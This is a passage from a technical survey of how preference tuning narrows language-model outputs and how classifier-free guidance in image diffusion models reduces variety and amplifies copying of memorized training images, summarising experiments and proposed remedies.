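Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model still gives its most likely answer, but the most likely answer to this request is a varied list with probabilities. They prove that such a list could in principle reproduce the starting model's whole distribution, but not that a real model's list will.

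In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. The researchers also applied it to Tülu 3 70B at successive stages of tuning. The base model had a variety score of 22.5%. After DPO, the score was 5.3% with direct requests and about 15% with verbalized sampling, two thirds of the base model's level. So tuning had left much of the variety in the model, even though direct requests no longer produced it.

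Part of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively. In a later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. Small models may also be unable to use it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that it removed at most 12% of the excess sampling error in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

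A method can make a model's answers more varied without making famous examples less common. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Verbalized sampling reduced GPT-4.1's divergence from those frequencies from 0.54 to 0.14, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 0.76 to 0.15. A plain list, which gives every state the same weight, had a divergence of 0.44 for both models. Verbalized sampling thus moves a model back toward the proportions of its training data, where well-known states are already common. It could undo amplification by tuning, but the model would still name California more often than Wyoming.

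### Amplified majorities

Typicality bias isn't necessary for collapse. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider raters who merely disagree. If a fraction p of them prefers output x to output y, a standard reward model learns a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The solution then multiplies the odds of x over y by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

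Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If two outputs start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first, then at β = 0.1 its odds become 4 to the 10th power, about a million to one, and the tuned model returns it 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% of raters prefer it, the model still returns it 88% of the time.

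Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which rewards the model both for varied outputs and for outputs that are likely under the starting model. A single number, β, controls both rewards. They propose separate weights, so that developers can ask for more variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. In their example, a DPO model was asked twice for a story about a doctor and a relative, and it named the doctor Amelia both times. Their version used the names Alanna and Emma Hughes. They found that their method increased variety with less damage to quality than raising the temperature, though very high settings still reduced quality.

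They also give a reason not to make representation fully proportional. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. Exaggerating the majority preference filters out some of those errors, as taking a vote would.

This mechanism can raise or lower a famous work's share of the output. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the famous portrait to any other image. At β = 0.1, its share rises from 20% to about 93%. If 60% instead prefer the other image, its share falls to 0.4%. Splitting the other groups into 800 images changes neither figure, because the reward multiplies each image's probability separately. The result depends on whether raters like a generic request to return the Mona Lisa, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

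### The "designed to mode collapse" argument

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that training would often produce a model with a narrow range of outputs "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization", whereas many researchers had treated lost variety as a training failure.

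They give two reasons. The first is that the odds between two outputs grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally likely under the starting model. The second is that when two outputs have equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and coding, where every correct answer scores 1, so training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

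In the portrait example, if raters reward all portraits equally and reject the loosely related images, the famous picture's share rises from 20% to 25%, only because the rejected images are gone. The share of ordinary portraits rises in proportion, from 60% to 75%.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs, usually 1, which it already favored before training. The formula predicts that training preserves the starting odds, which explains why the two answers didn't even out but doesn't fully explain the collapse. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training process itself must have narrowed the model's answers further.

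Their fix adds a bonus to the reward of good but unlikely outputs, chosen to cancel the differences in starting probability. It is in effect typicality bias in reverse, with α = −β, which makes the power zero. Many runs with the bonus gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. If one famous picture and 600 ordinary portraits were all equally good, a perfect version of the fix would show the famous one about once in 600 requests.

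The title of their paper overstates the result. They also show that at higher values of β, the same objective can have solutions with several likely outputs. In one example, a likely output has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The solution favors the likely output when β is above about 0.13 and the rarer one when β is below that. With a weak penalty, training can therefore move a model away from the outputs it initially favored. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but it counts only a probability of exactly zero as collapse, so a model that returns one answer 99.9999% of the time wouldn't qualify.

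### Data or objective

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the preference data, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the objective. Slocum and colleagues also blame the objective, specifically the KL penalty, which is odd because weakening the penalty makes the collapse worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure toward collapse to the maximization of average reward, which the penalty opposes. A weaker version of Slocum and colleagues' point still holds, which is that the penalty protects variety poorly at the strengths developers choose.

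In the formula, the raters' typicality bias (α) does much harm only when the penalty (β) is weak. For two equally useful jokes, one of which starts out ten times as likely as the other, unbiased raters leave the odds at 10 to 1 for any β. With α = 0.2, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1 if β = 0.1, but only to about 13 to 1 if β = 2.

The accounts differ more in which outputs they imply tuning will favor. A low β magnifies any gap in reward, whether it comes from length, politeness or chance, so tuning may favor an output that was originally rare. Only typicality bias gives a reason to expect tuning to favor outputs that were already likely, and therefore heavily repeated works. Evidence that tuned models are less varied fits both accounts, and so does the success of verbalized sampling, which should help a collapsed model whatever the cause. A better test would hold β fixed and train on two sets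 of preferences, one with the typicality bias removed.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that collecting more preference data wouldn't solve either problem, because both come from the tuning target itself. In their experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, more examples from the distribution the models were supposed to match brought them closer to its variety, whether they started with too little or too much.

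Real training runs also stop before reaching the optimal solution. Neither account covers SFT, the stage in which Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of models lost most of its variety. That line's variety rose slightly during later reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

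## Experiments that change the guidance scale

Guidance strength is a single number, so researchers can change it while keeping the network, the prompt and the starting noise the same.

### Variety at different scales

Ho and Salimans ran the earliest of these experiments. They trained models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and vehicles, and generated 50,000 images at each of many scales from 1 to 5. They used two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the generated images as a group with real ones, so both poor images and missing variety make it worse. The Inception Score is higher when a separate network can classify each image confidently. Their larger model had these results:

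| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

As the guidance scale rises, the images keep getting easier to classify, which fits the idea that guidance favors whatever is distinctive of the prompt. But above a scale of about 1.3, the images as a group match real photographs less and less closely.

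Neither score measures variety alone. A model that always returned the same perfect photograph for each class would get the best possible Inception Score. FID also gets worse when colors are too saturated, as Ho and Salimans noticed they were in their strongly guided images. They judged the loss of variety by eye, from grids of images such as malamutes (a breed of sled dog) at different guidance scales.

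Later researchers measured quality and variety separately, as precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones. Recall is the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists both for several ImageNet models with and without guidance. Guidance raised the precision of DiT-XL/2 from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowered its recall from 0.67 to 0.57. For SiT-XL/2, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and recall fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The loss was smaller for two other models on the list, VDM++ and MDTv2, whose recall fell by only 0.01.

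The trend also appears with text prompts. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image model, the prompt "a photo of a" followed by each ImageNet class name. Recall and the Vendi score both fell as they raised the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5. At 7.5, ten images of a class had an average Vendi score of about 4.3, which means they were about as varied as four completely different images. The lowest scale was 3.5, so the experiment shows the effect of strengthening guidance but doesn't include a comparison with no guidance.

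### Which kind of picture gains

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction that guidance favors the kind of picture the sampler generates from zero noise. They ran FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, on prompts that leave a two-way choice open, such as which way the subject faces (left or right) or what color a flower is.

The researchers screened 54 prompts and kept 29 for which the rarer option made up at least 15% of the clearly classifiable images generated without guidance. For each prompt, they generated 512 images at each guidance scale (1, 2, 4, 8 and 12), using the same 512 starting noises every time. They labeled the images with a second model that can answer questions about pictures, and counted a label only if that model assigned one option at least seven times the probability of the other. For left and right, they also used it to label the mirror image, which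 cancels any bias toward one side.

To find the zero-noise picture, the researchers took ordinary noise and removed its coarse structure, which determines a picture's layout, but kept the fine grain. They did not use an array of zeros because it is unlike the noise used in training and produced badly distorted images with some prompts. They generated eight pictures per prompt from the modified noise at scale 12 and made a prediction only if all eight clearly showed the same option.

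The predicted option's share grew with the guidance scale. Pfrommer and colleagues highlight the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller. Without guidance, the split on these prompts was close to even, with the predicted option's share below 60%. The other option still appeared even at high scales.

One weakness of the design is that the predictions also come from images generated at scale 12. If guidance had already made 90% of ordinary images face left, eight ordinary images would all face left 43% of the time, even if zero noise had no special role. If the share were only 70%, all eight would face left just 6% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that guidance can make an even split uneven, but it supports the zero-noise explanation best where ordinary images at scale 12 kept much of their variety.

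Two further tests also covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and models trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 images per prompt or class at each scale. The researchers sorted the unguided images into as many as 16 clusters and followed each cluster as the scale rose. The clusters moved away from the average unprompted image but did not move overall in randomly chosen directions. Guidance also thinned out the images on the side of each cluster farthest from that average. Both results match the theory, which predicts exaggerated features and shortened outer tails.

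The favored picture seems to be typical. As Pfrommer and colleagues removed more of the coarse noise, the images for four test prompts converged on what they call a "canonical, centered composition".

### Early and late guidance

Guidance first makes rare kinds of picture rarer, then makes pictures of the same kind more alike. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analyse a prompt that covers several kinds of picture, some more common than others. Early in denoising, heavy noise hides the differences between the kinds, and guidance pushes every run toward their weighted average, which lies closer to the common ones. In the middle stage, each run settles on one kind. A run close enough to a rare kind will still end there at any guidance scale, but early guidance leaves few runs that close. In the last stage, guidance pulls runs of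 the same kind closer together.

Pfrommer and colleagues' theorem rules out this last effect because they assume that pictures of each kind vary as much as unprompted pictures do. Jin and colleagues assume that pictures of each kind vary less, which is more realistic.

To test the early stage, Jin and colleagues used the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Most images showed large windows and cool tones when the guidance scale was high throughout or started high and then dropped. Layouts and colors varied more when the scale started low and then rose. To test the late stage, they started from identical noise, added small random changes partway through, and continued at either a low or a high scale. For a prompt describing a futuristic city, the high scale produced nearly identical flying cars. The mean squared difference between images was 0.0025 at the high scale and 0.0103 at the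 low one. These are demonstrations on single prompts, and the researchers judged the bathrooms by eye.

Their larger tests are harder to interpret. With ten sampling steps, their variety score stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 as constant guidance rose from 3 to 9. Over the same range, color saturation doubled and FID rose from 28 to 39. Damaged images can differ in ways that a variety score counts, so meaningful variety may have fallen even though the score barely changed.

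### Bringing variety back

If guidance removes variety at the beginning and end of denoising, leaving it out at those stages should restore some. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels and uses the ordinary prompted prediction at all others.

Li and colleagues compared this method with one of their own, which keeps guidance the same and changes the starting noise. At the first step, they measure how much the prompt changes the network's estimate of the finished picture. They then adjust the noise slightly to reduce this change, and add a little fresh noise to keep the starting points varied. They reason that when the prompt changes the first estimate a lot, different runs end up with the same picture. Across 1,000 prompts, those that changed the estimate more on average produced less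 varied images, with a rank correlation of −0.4.

The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at scale 7.5. The highest possible Vendi score is 10.

| Method | Recall | Vendi score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance throughout | 0.503 | 4.27 | 0.831 |
| Guidance for 80% of the process | 0.564 | 4.59 | 0.826 |
| Guidance for 50% of the process | 0.603 | 4.86 | 0.810 |
| Guidance throughout, noise changed slightly | 0.528 | 4.42 | 0.837 |
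| Guidance for 80%, noise changed slightly | 0.576 | 4.77 | 0.826 |

Limiting guidance to half of the process raised recall by 0.10 and lowered precision by only 0.02. It also improved FID, from 16.7 to 15.7, so the restored variety did not consist only of bad images. The Vendi score rose by 0.32 with guidance for 80% of the process, by 0.15 with the changed noise and by 0.50 with both. The gains are roughly additive, which suggests that the two methods restore partly different variety.

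Limited guidance doesn't always add much variety. In a test by Jin and colleagues at scale 9 with 20 sampling steps, the variety score was 1.202 with limited guidance and 1.201 with constant guidance. Their schedule, which gradually raises guidance toward the middle of sampling and then lowers it, scored 1.231.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a batch of starting noises together so that the network's first estimates of the finished pictures spread out as widely as possible. In a toy example, eight common clusters hold 80% of the data and eight rare ones hold 20%. Ordinary guided samples landed only in the common clusters, while samples from the adjusted noises reached all sixteen.

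The gains were smaller with real models. On 2,000 captions of everyday photographs, the Vendi score for five images rose from 4.74 to 4.80 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 4.25 to 4.40 with Stable Diffusion 3. The maximum score is 5, so there was little room for improvement. The added variety still had some practical use. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier of pet breeds on one real photograph and 16 generated images per breed. Its accuracy was 54.2% with images from the adjusted noises and 52.2% with images from ordinary noises.

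These remedies support different conclusions about cause. Limiting guidance to part of the process changes only guidance, so any variety that returns is variety that guidance had removed. Changing the noise shows that the model can still produce the missing kinds of picture at a high scale, but not that guidance made them rare, because the same change might also add variety without guidance. Researchers would need to repeat the noise change at scale 1 to find out.

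### Famous works in these experiments

None of these experiments measured how close the outputs came to a well-known training item, and most of the prompts could hardly have revealed convergence on one. A class such as "malamute" has no famous member, and when the choice is between facing left and facing right, neither option is a famous work. Recall does compare outputs with real images, but it counts a celebrated photograph the same as an obscure one. The experiments do give evidence of convergence on a typical output. Lee and colleagues describe the repeated images from Stable Diffusion 3 as a "narrow visual prototype", and Pfrommer and colleagues call the zero-noise sample "prototypical".

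The closest thing to evidence about famous works is an example from Li and colleagues. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "Van Gogh painting", and with ordinary guidance the images often converged on one well-known picture, apparently *The Starry Night*. Limited guidance and two other methods for increasing variety often gave the same result. Changing the starting noise produced a wider range of paintings, although the well-known one still appeared.

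This example shows that a guided model can settle on a famous example, but it doesn't show that guidance is the cause. The prompt names an artist, so it isn't generic, and the comparison includes no images at scale 1. *The Starry Night* might dominate even without guidance because the training data contains so many copies of it. Limiting guidance to the middle of the process didn't break the pattern, which fits that explanation, although the remaining guidance could also be responsible.

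A direct test would use the design of Pfrommer and colleagues. Researchers would give one model the prompt "portrait painting" at several guidance scales, starting from the same initial noise samples at each scale, and count how many outputs show a recognizable work.

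## Guidance and the copying of training images

Researchers who study copying usually work with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a list of prompts already known to trigger near-copies. Their work shows how guidance can turn a stored image into a frequent output, but it is less informative about generic prompts because it mostly starts from images the model has memorized under specific captions.

### Early studies and the role of duplicates

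In 2023, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Gowthami Somepalli showed that image generators can reproduce training images. According to *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024), Carlini's team generated huge numbers of images and looked for outputs that were suspiciously alike, while Somepalli's team searched the training data for the closest match to each output. Both teams found that models are more likely to reproduce images that appear many times in the training data.

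Ma and colleagues measured the effect of duplicate training images in models that generate faces without a prompt. They trained a model on 2,500 celebrity faces, drew 10,000 random outputs and counted the training images that the model had copied. The count was 0 with no repeated images, 65 when images were repeated 5 times in the training data, and 237 when they were repeated 10 times. With only 250 faces, tripling the training time raised the count from 0 to 120. These models had no prompt for guidance to strengthen, so repetition and long training were enough to cause copying without guidance.

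Most later studies use a list of 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes three kinds of copying among these prompts. Some prompts return the training image they were paired with, pixel for pixel, and others return a different training image. In the third kind, which researchers call template copying, the output shares the layout of a training image but differs in color or style.

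The prompts on this list are very specific. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as a dealer's caption for a 2020 Honda off-road vehicle in Connecticut and a headline about Gabriel García Márquez's papers going to Austin. Many of the prompts name celebrities or films, but the model often returns an ordinary press or product photo rather than a famous work.

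### Three meanings of "sharp"

People often say that guidance makes a model's output sharper, which can mean crisper pictures, a narrower range of outputs, or a steep peak in the model's probability at one picture. Only the steep peak is closely tied to copying.

Guidance makes pictures crisper whether or not the model has memorized anything. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) traces the improvement to the network's estimates of the finished picture, which vary less than real data. Guidance restores the missing variance but makes the estimates less accurate. A rule based on this idea recovers the guidance scales that developers had picked by hand for eleven models. Ma and colleagues also saw pictures get crisper as the scale rose. At scale 1, some memorized images were already fully detailed, while images the model hadn't memorized were fuzzy and gained the most from guidance.

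When a model copies a training image, its outputs often vary little, because a memorized prompt tends to produce the same picture from any starting noise. But similar outputs are not always copies, and a model can copy an image only some of the time. Ma and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce 76 images it was known to have memorized. With the best prompt, the model reproduced 61 of the images every time and the other 15 between 5 and 96 times.

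A peak is steep when the model's probability falls off quickly around one image. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures this with the curvature of the log-probability. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the curvature is −1/σ², so it is −1 when σ = 1 and −100 when σ = 0.1. An image can change in thousands of directions, each with its own curvature. Around a memorized image, most of these directions are steep, because almost any change produces an image to which the model assigns a very low probability.

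Jeon and colleagues deliberately produced such a peak by training a small model on handwritten digits, with many different 3s but only a single image of a 9, repeated many times. The curvature was much more strongly negative around the 9 than around the 3s, and the difference was visible from the first denoising step.

Measuring every curvature is too slow for a large model, so Jeon and colleagues looked for a faster method. They showed that steepness is related to the gap between the network's predictions with and without the prompt, which *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* had already used to detect copying. Suppose the unprompted outputs form a bell curve with variance 1. If the prompt narrows the variance to 0.5, the average squared gap between the two scores is 0.5, and if it narrows the variance to 0.01, the average is 98.

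They tested a refined version of this measure on the 500 known memorized prompts and 500 ordinary ones from other collections. Using only the first denoising step and four starting noises per prompt, it caught 98% of the memorized prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it caught about 90% at the same false-alarm rate.

The steep peak is a strong sign of copying, and it is present in the model's prompted prediction before guidance is applied. The gap may also be large for prompts that produce images similar to one another but original. Li and colleagues found that ordinary prompts with a larger gap tended to produce less varied images. Jeon and colleagues used ordinary captions and user prompts for comparison, so their test can't show how well the measure separates copying from uniformity without copying.

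### How guidance amplifies a memorized image

Guidance multiplies the same gap, so at any given scale it has a stronger effect on memorized prompts. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) trace this effect from the first denoising step to the last. Each noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished image, and their analysis uses these estimates. Guidance combines the estimates with and without the prompt the same way it combines the noise predictions. Let x* be the memorized training image and μ the average of all training images.

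At the first step, the array is pure noise. Without a prompt the network has nothing to go on, so its estimate is close to μ. With a memorized prompt, its estimate may already be close to x*. The guided estimate is then

μ + g(x* − μ)

If a single number in the picture is 0.5 in the average image and 0.8 in x*, the guided estimate is 0.8 at g = 1, 1.4 at g = 3 and 2.75 at g = 7.5, the scale used in most of these studies. Guidance overshoots x*, but in the same direction whatever the starting noise.

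The sampler then moves the array part of the way toward this estimate. Compared with a step that ignored the prompt, the guided step shifts the array by

g × η × (estimate with the prompt − estimate without it)

where η depends on the noise schedule. In the example the gap is 0.3. If η is 0.1, the shift is 0.03 at g = 1 and 0.225 at g = 7.5. The array therefore picks up traces of x* much faster with guidance. At the next step, the network sees those traces even when it makes its prediction without the prompt, so its unprompted estimate also begins to move toward x*.

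Kim and colleagues use a simplified model to show how the gap changes during this process. Suppose the network gives x* a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, a difference of about 0.5. When the evidence in the array favors x* by 30 to 1, the probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03, and the difference grows to 0.94. When the evidence reaches 100,000 to 1, both probabilities are at least 0.99 and the difference nearly vanishes. A small gap can therefore mean that both predictions favor x* or that neither does.

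At the last step, the output is simply the guided estimate. Its difference from x* is

(estimate with the prompt − x*) + (g − 1) × (estimate with the prompt − estimate without it)

The table shows the output for three unprompted estimates, when x* is 0.80 and the prompted estimate is 0.79.

| Estimate without the prompt | Output at g = 1 | Output at g = 3 | Output at g = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
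| 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 2.675 |

Without guidance, the output is close to x* in every row because it depends only on the prompted estimate. With guidance, the output is close to x* only if the unprompted estimate has also moved close to x*. Strong guidance at the last step can therefore prevent a close copy, but guidance at the early steps makes one more likely because it moves the array toward x*.

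Guidance therefore strengthens an existing memory but does not create one, because both formulas produce x* only if the network's prompted estimate already contains it. Guidance can still make copying more common. An image that the model would return from a few starting noises at g = 1 could come back from most of them at g = 7.5, because early guidance pulls in runs that would otherwise have ended elsewhere.

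Kim and colleagues tested the account on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 of Webster's prompts and their training images. They generated 20 images per prompt and called a prompt memorized if at least one image had a copy-detection score above 0.7. By this measure, 135 prompts were memorized. The network's first prompted estimate was closer to the training image for these prompts than for the other 311, and the first guided estimate was closer to μ + g(x* − μ). Over the first few steps, the typical error of the prompted estimate fell sharply for the memorized prompts but grew for the others. The gap between the two estimates peaked early and then shrank, as the simplified model predicts. Another sampler and two other models gave similar results.

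All of these runs used a guidance scale of 7.5, so they confirm the steps of the mechanism at that scale but don't show how much copying would remain at a lower one. The theory also doesn't yet cover flow models, a newer, related type of image generator.

### What the formula implies for a generic prompt

The first-step result assumes that the prompt leads to one image. A generic prompt leads to many, so the network's first estimate is close to their average. In the invented portrait example, one famous picture makes up 20% of the outputs for "portrait painting". Suppose a number in the image is 0.8 in the famous picture, 0.4 on average in the other outputs and 0.5 on average across all training images. The prompted estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. At g = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.48 − 0.5) = 0.35, so the first step moves away from the famous picture.

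If the famous picture instead made up 60% of the outputs, the prompted estimate would be 0.64 and the guided one 1.55, on the famous picture's side of the average. The mechanism that Kim and colleagues describe therefore requires one image to already dominate the outputs for its prompt. A caption for one particular photograph easily meets that condition, but "portrait painting" meets it only if the model has learned to produce mostly one picture for that prompt.

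### Delaying guidance

If early guidance pulls runs toward a memorized image, starting it later should reduce copying. Jain and colleagues tried this and found surprisingly abrupt changes. Noise levels in their model run from 1,000 down to 0, and their sampler moves down 20 levels at a time. For one prompt, a headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show, the model returned the memorized picture when guidance started at level 779 or earlier, but produced a new one when guidance started one step later, at level 759.

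They call the region before this switch an attraction basin, a set of intermediate arrays from which guidance leads to the same memorized image. The switch comes just after a sudden drop in the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so a sampler can detect the switch while running. In some models the drop comes at the same step for every prompt, while in others its timing depends on both the prompt and the starting noise.

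Jain and colleagues tested delayed guidance in four settings. The table lists the 95th percentile of the copy-detection scores, the score that only one output in twenty exceeds.

| Model and training data | Guidance throughout | Guidance delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, further trained on 10,000 captioned images | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, further trained on ten classes of photographs | 0.37 | 0.28 |
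| Stable Diffusion 1.4, further trained with 200 items repeated 200 times each | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 as released, with the 500 known prompts | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Delaying guidance lowered the scores in every setting, but least for the released model, whose average score fell from 0.55 to 0.30. One in twenty of that model's outputs still scored above 0.87, well over the usual thresholds for a copy. Using more training data also lowered the score. When Jain and colleagues used 100,000 captioned images instead of 10,000, the score with guidance throughout was only 0.40.

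This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because Jain and colleagues set the scale to 0 rather than 1 before the switch. In their formula, as in the one used here, a scale of 0 makes the sampler ignore the prompt, so the early steps lost both guidance and the prompt. A run that used the ordinary prompted prediction at those steps might still have copied the training image, since a memorized prompt can lead the sampler to x* without amplification. The results show that copying depends on the prompt's influence in the early steps, but not how much of that influence comes from guidance.

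Changing the starting noise can also reduce copying. Jeon and colleagues adjusted the noise until the steepness gap at the first step was small, without changing the prompt or the network. This lowered the copy-detection scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and kept the images close to their prompts, so even a memorized prompt can produce new images from some starting noise. Their method resembles the one Li and colleagues used to restore variety.

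### Copying at different guidance scales

Few measurements of copying include a guidance scale of 1, because most studies fix the scale at a single value. For example, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) compares ways of preventing copying on Webster's 500 prompts, always at a scale of 7.5.

An early version of *How Diffusion Models Memorize* included runs without guidance. Kim and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 436 prompts at guidance scales of 1 (no guidance) and 7.5, and the copying scores were consistently higher at 7.5. However, their score averaged the similarity between an output and its training image with the similarity between the outputs themselves. Guidance makes outputs more alike even when the model copies nothing, so part of the increase could come from lost variety.

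Ma and colleagues tested six training images at guidance scales from 0 to 7, in steps of 1. The model was known to have memorized four of them. It was not known to have memorized the other two and showed no sign of copying them. At a scale of 0, the outputs were unrelated to the training images. From 1 upward, the outputs for the four memorized images moved steadily closer to the originals. Some outputs only resembled the original at low scales and became exact copies at higher ones, but other starting noises produced exact copies of the same images at a scale of 1. Ma and colleagues concluded that the copying begins in the prompted prediction and that guidance amplifies it.

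That result supports the account by Kim and colleagues well, though it rests on six images judged by eye. Ma and colleagues also used prompts that a computer had optimized to bring out each image, which were blends of words that no user could type. Such prompts show what the model has stored, but not how often ordinary requests would reproduce it.

In the most systematic test, *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 50,000 captioned 3D objects and generated shapes from training captions at six guidance scales. They measured copying by comparing how close the generated shapes came to the training set with how close real shapes left out of training came. Copying was low at scales of 0 and 1, highest at 3 and lower again above that. A larger model and one that used class labels instead of captions showed the same pattern.

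One example is a caption for a table lamp with a conical shade and a cylindrical base. A smaller distance means a closer match to some training shape.

| Guidance scale | Distance to the nearest training shape |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,748 |
| 1 | 3,482 |
| 3 | 1,076 |
| 5 | 4,202 |
| 7 | 4,134 |
| 10 | 2,610 |

At a guidance scale of 3, the model almost reproduced the lamp in the training image. At 1, only the base was similar, and at higher scales the model exaggerated one part of the caption, such as the base or the shade. Pu and colleagues think that strong guidance disrupts copying because the model overemphasizes part of the prompt. Another possible reason, based on the last-step formula, is that a high g also magnifies any remaining difference between the two predictions.

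The low score at a guidance scale of 1 is harder to interpret. Shapes generated without guidance were poor, and a malformed lamp can't closely match a training lamp even if the model has stored one. Guidance may have increased copying partly by making the outputs good enough to count as copies. The peak at 3 may also not carry over to images. When Pu and colleagues trained matching image and shape models on the same objects, the image model copied more.

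In another experiment relevant to generic prompts, they trained separate models with captions that were phrases, sentences or whole paragraphs. Copying increased with the amount of detail, and specific class labels also led to more copying than broad ones. The network can associate a detailed caption with a single training item because few items fit it, while a broad label fits many.

### The role of text embeddings

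Before an image model uses a prompt, a text encoder turns it into embeddings, one for each position in a fixed-length sequence. Some recent work looks for the cause of copying in these embeddings instead of in the sampler. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, study CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP allows 77 positions and fills the unused ones by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. Its training optimizes only the end marker's embedding, which has to summarize the whole prompt. The repeated markers have nearly the same embedding, so a short prompt gives the image model dozens of near-copies of one summary.

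Kim and No tested what each part of a prompt's embeddings contributes, using 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image. They replaced some embeddings with zeros and compared the new output with the original. When they zeroed the end marker and the padding, leaving only the prompt's own words, the similarity was only 0.04 and the images were no longer coherent. When they zeroed the words instead, the similarity was 0.42 and the images still looked much like the originals.

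Two proposed fixes need no retraining. One fills the unused positions with an exclamation mark and removes the end marker's embedding. The other removes part of the padding. Both reduced copying and made images from different starting noises varied again, with no loss of quality.

This account complements the guidance account. The embeddings determine the prompted prediction, and guidance multiplies the difference between that prediction and the unprompted one. If the embeddings point less strongly to x*, that difference is smaller. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also tries to prevent copying at this stage, by changing how the image model attends to the text.

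The embedding account competes with the duplicate explanation, at least for Stable Diffusion 2. Kim and colleagues give the counts for Webster's 500 candidate prompts for each model.

| Result | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the paired training image | 86 | 4 |
| Copy of another training image | 30 | 0 |
| Template copy | 229 | 215 |
| No copy found | 155 | 281 |

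Near-exact copies almost disappeared in the newer model. Kim and No attribute this to its new text encoder, which no longer fills unused positions with the end marker. Ma and colleagues, who also found no exact copies in version 2.1, think this is probably because the developers removed duplicates from the training data. Both changes came with the same release, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects. Template copies remained almost as common. Removing exact duplicates would leave many slightly different versions of a picture in the data, and a model could still learn their shared layout.

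Padding alone can't cause copying. Kim and No note that all known memorized prompts take up fewer than 40 positions, which leaves more than 30 repeated padding markers. A prompt like "a portrait" leaves even more, over 70. If padding were enough, the shortest and most generic prompts would be the most likely to return training images, but the known cases are mostly captions for one particular picture.

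## Language models compared before and after tuning

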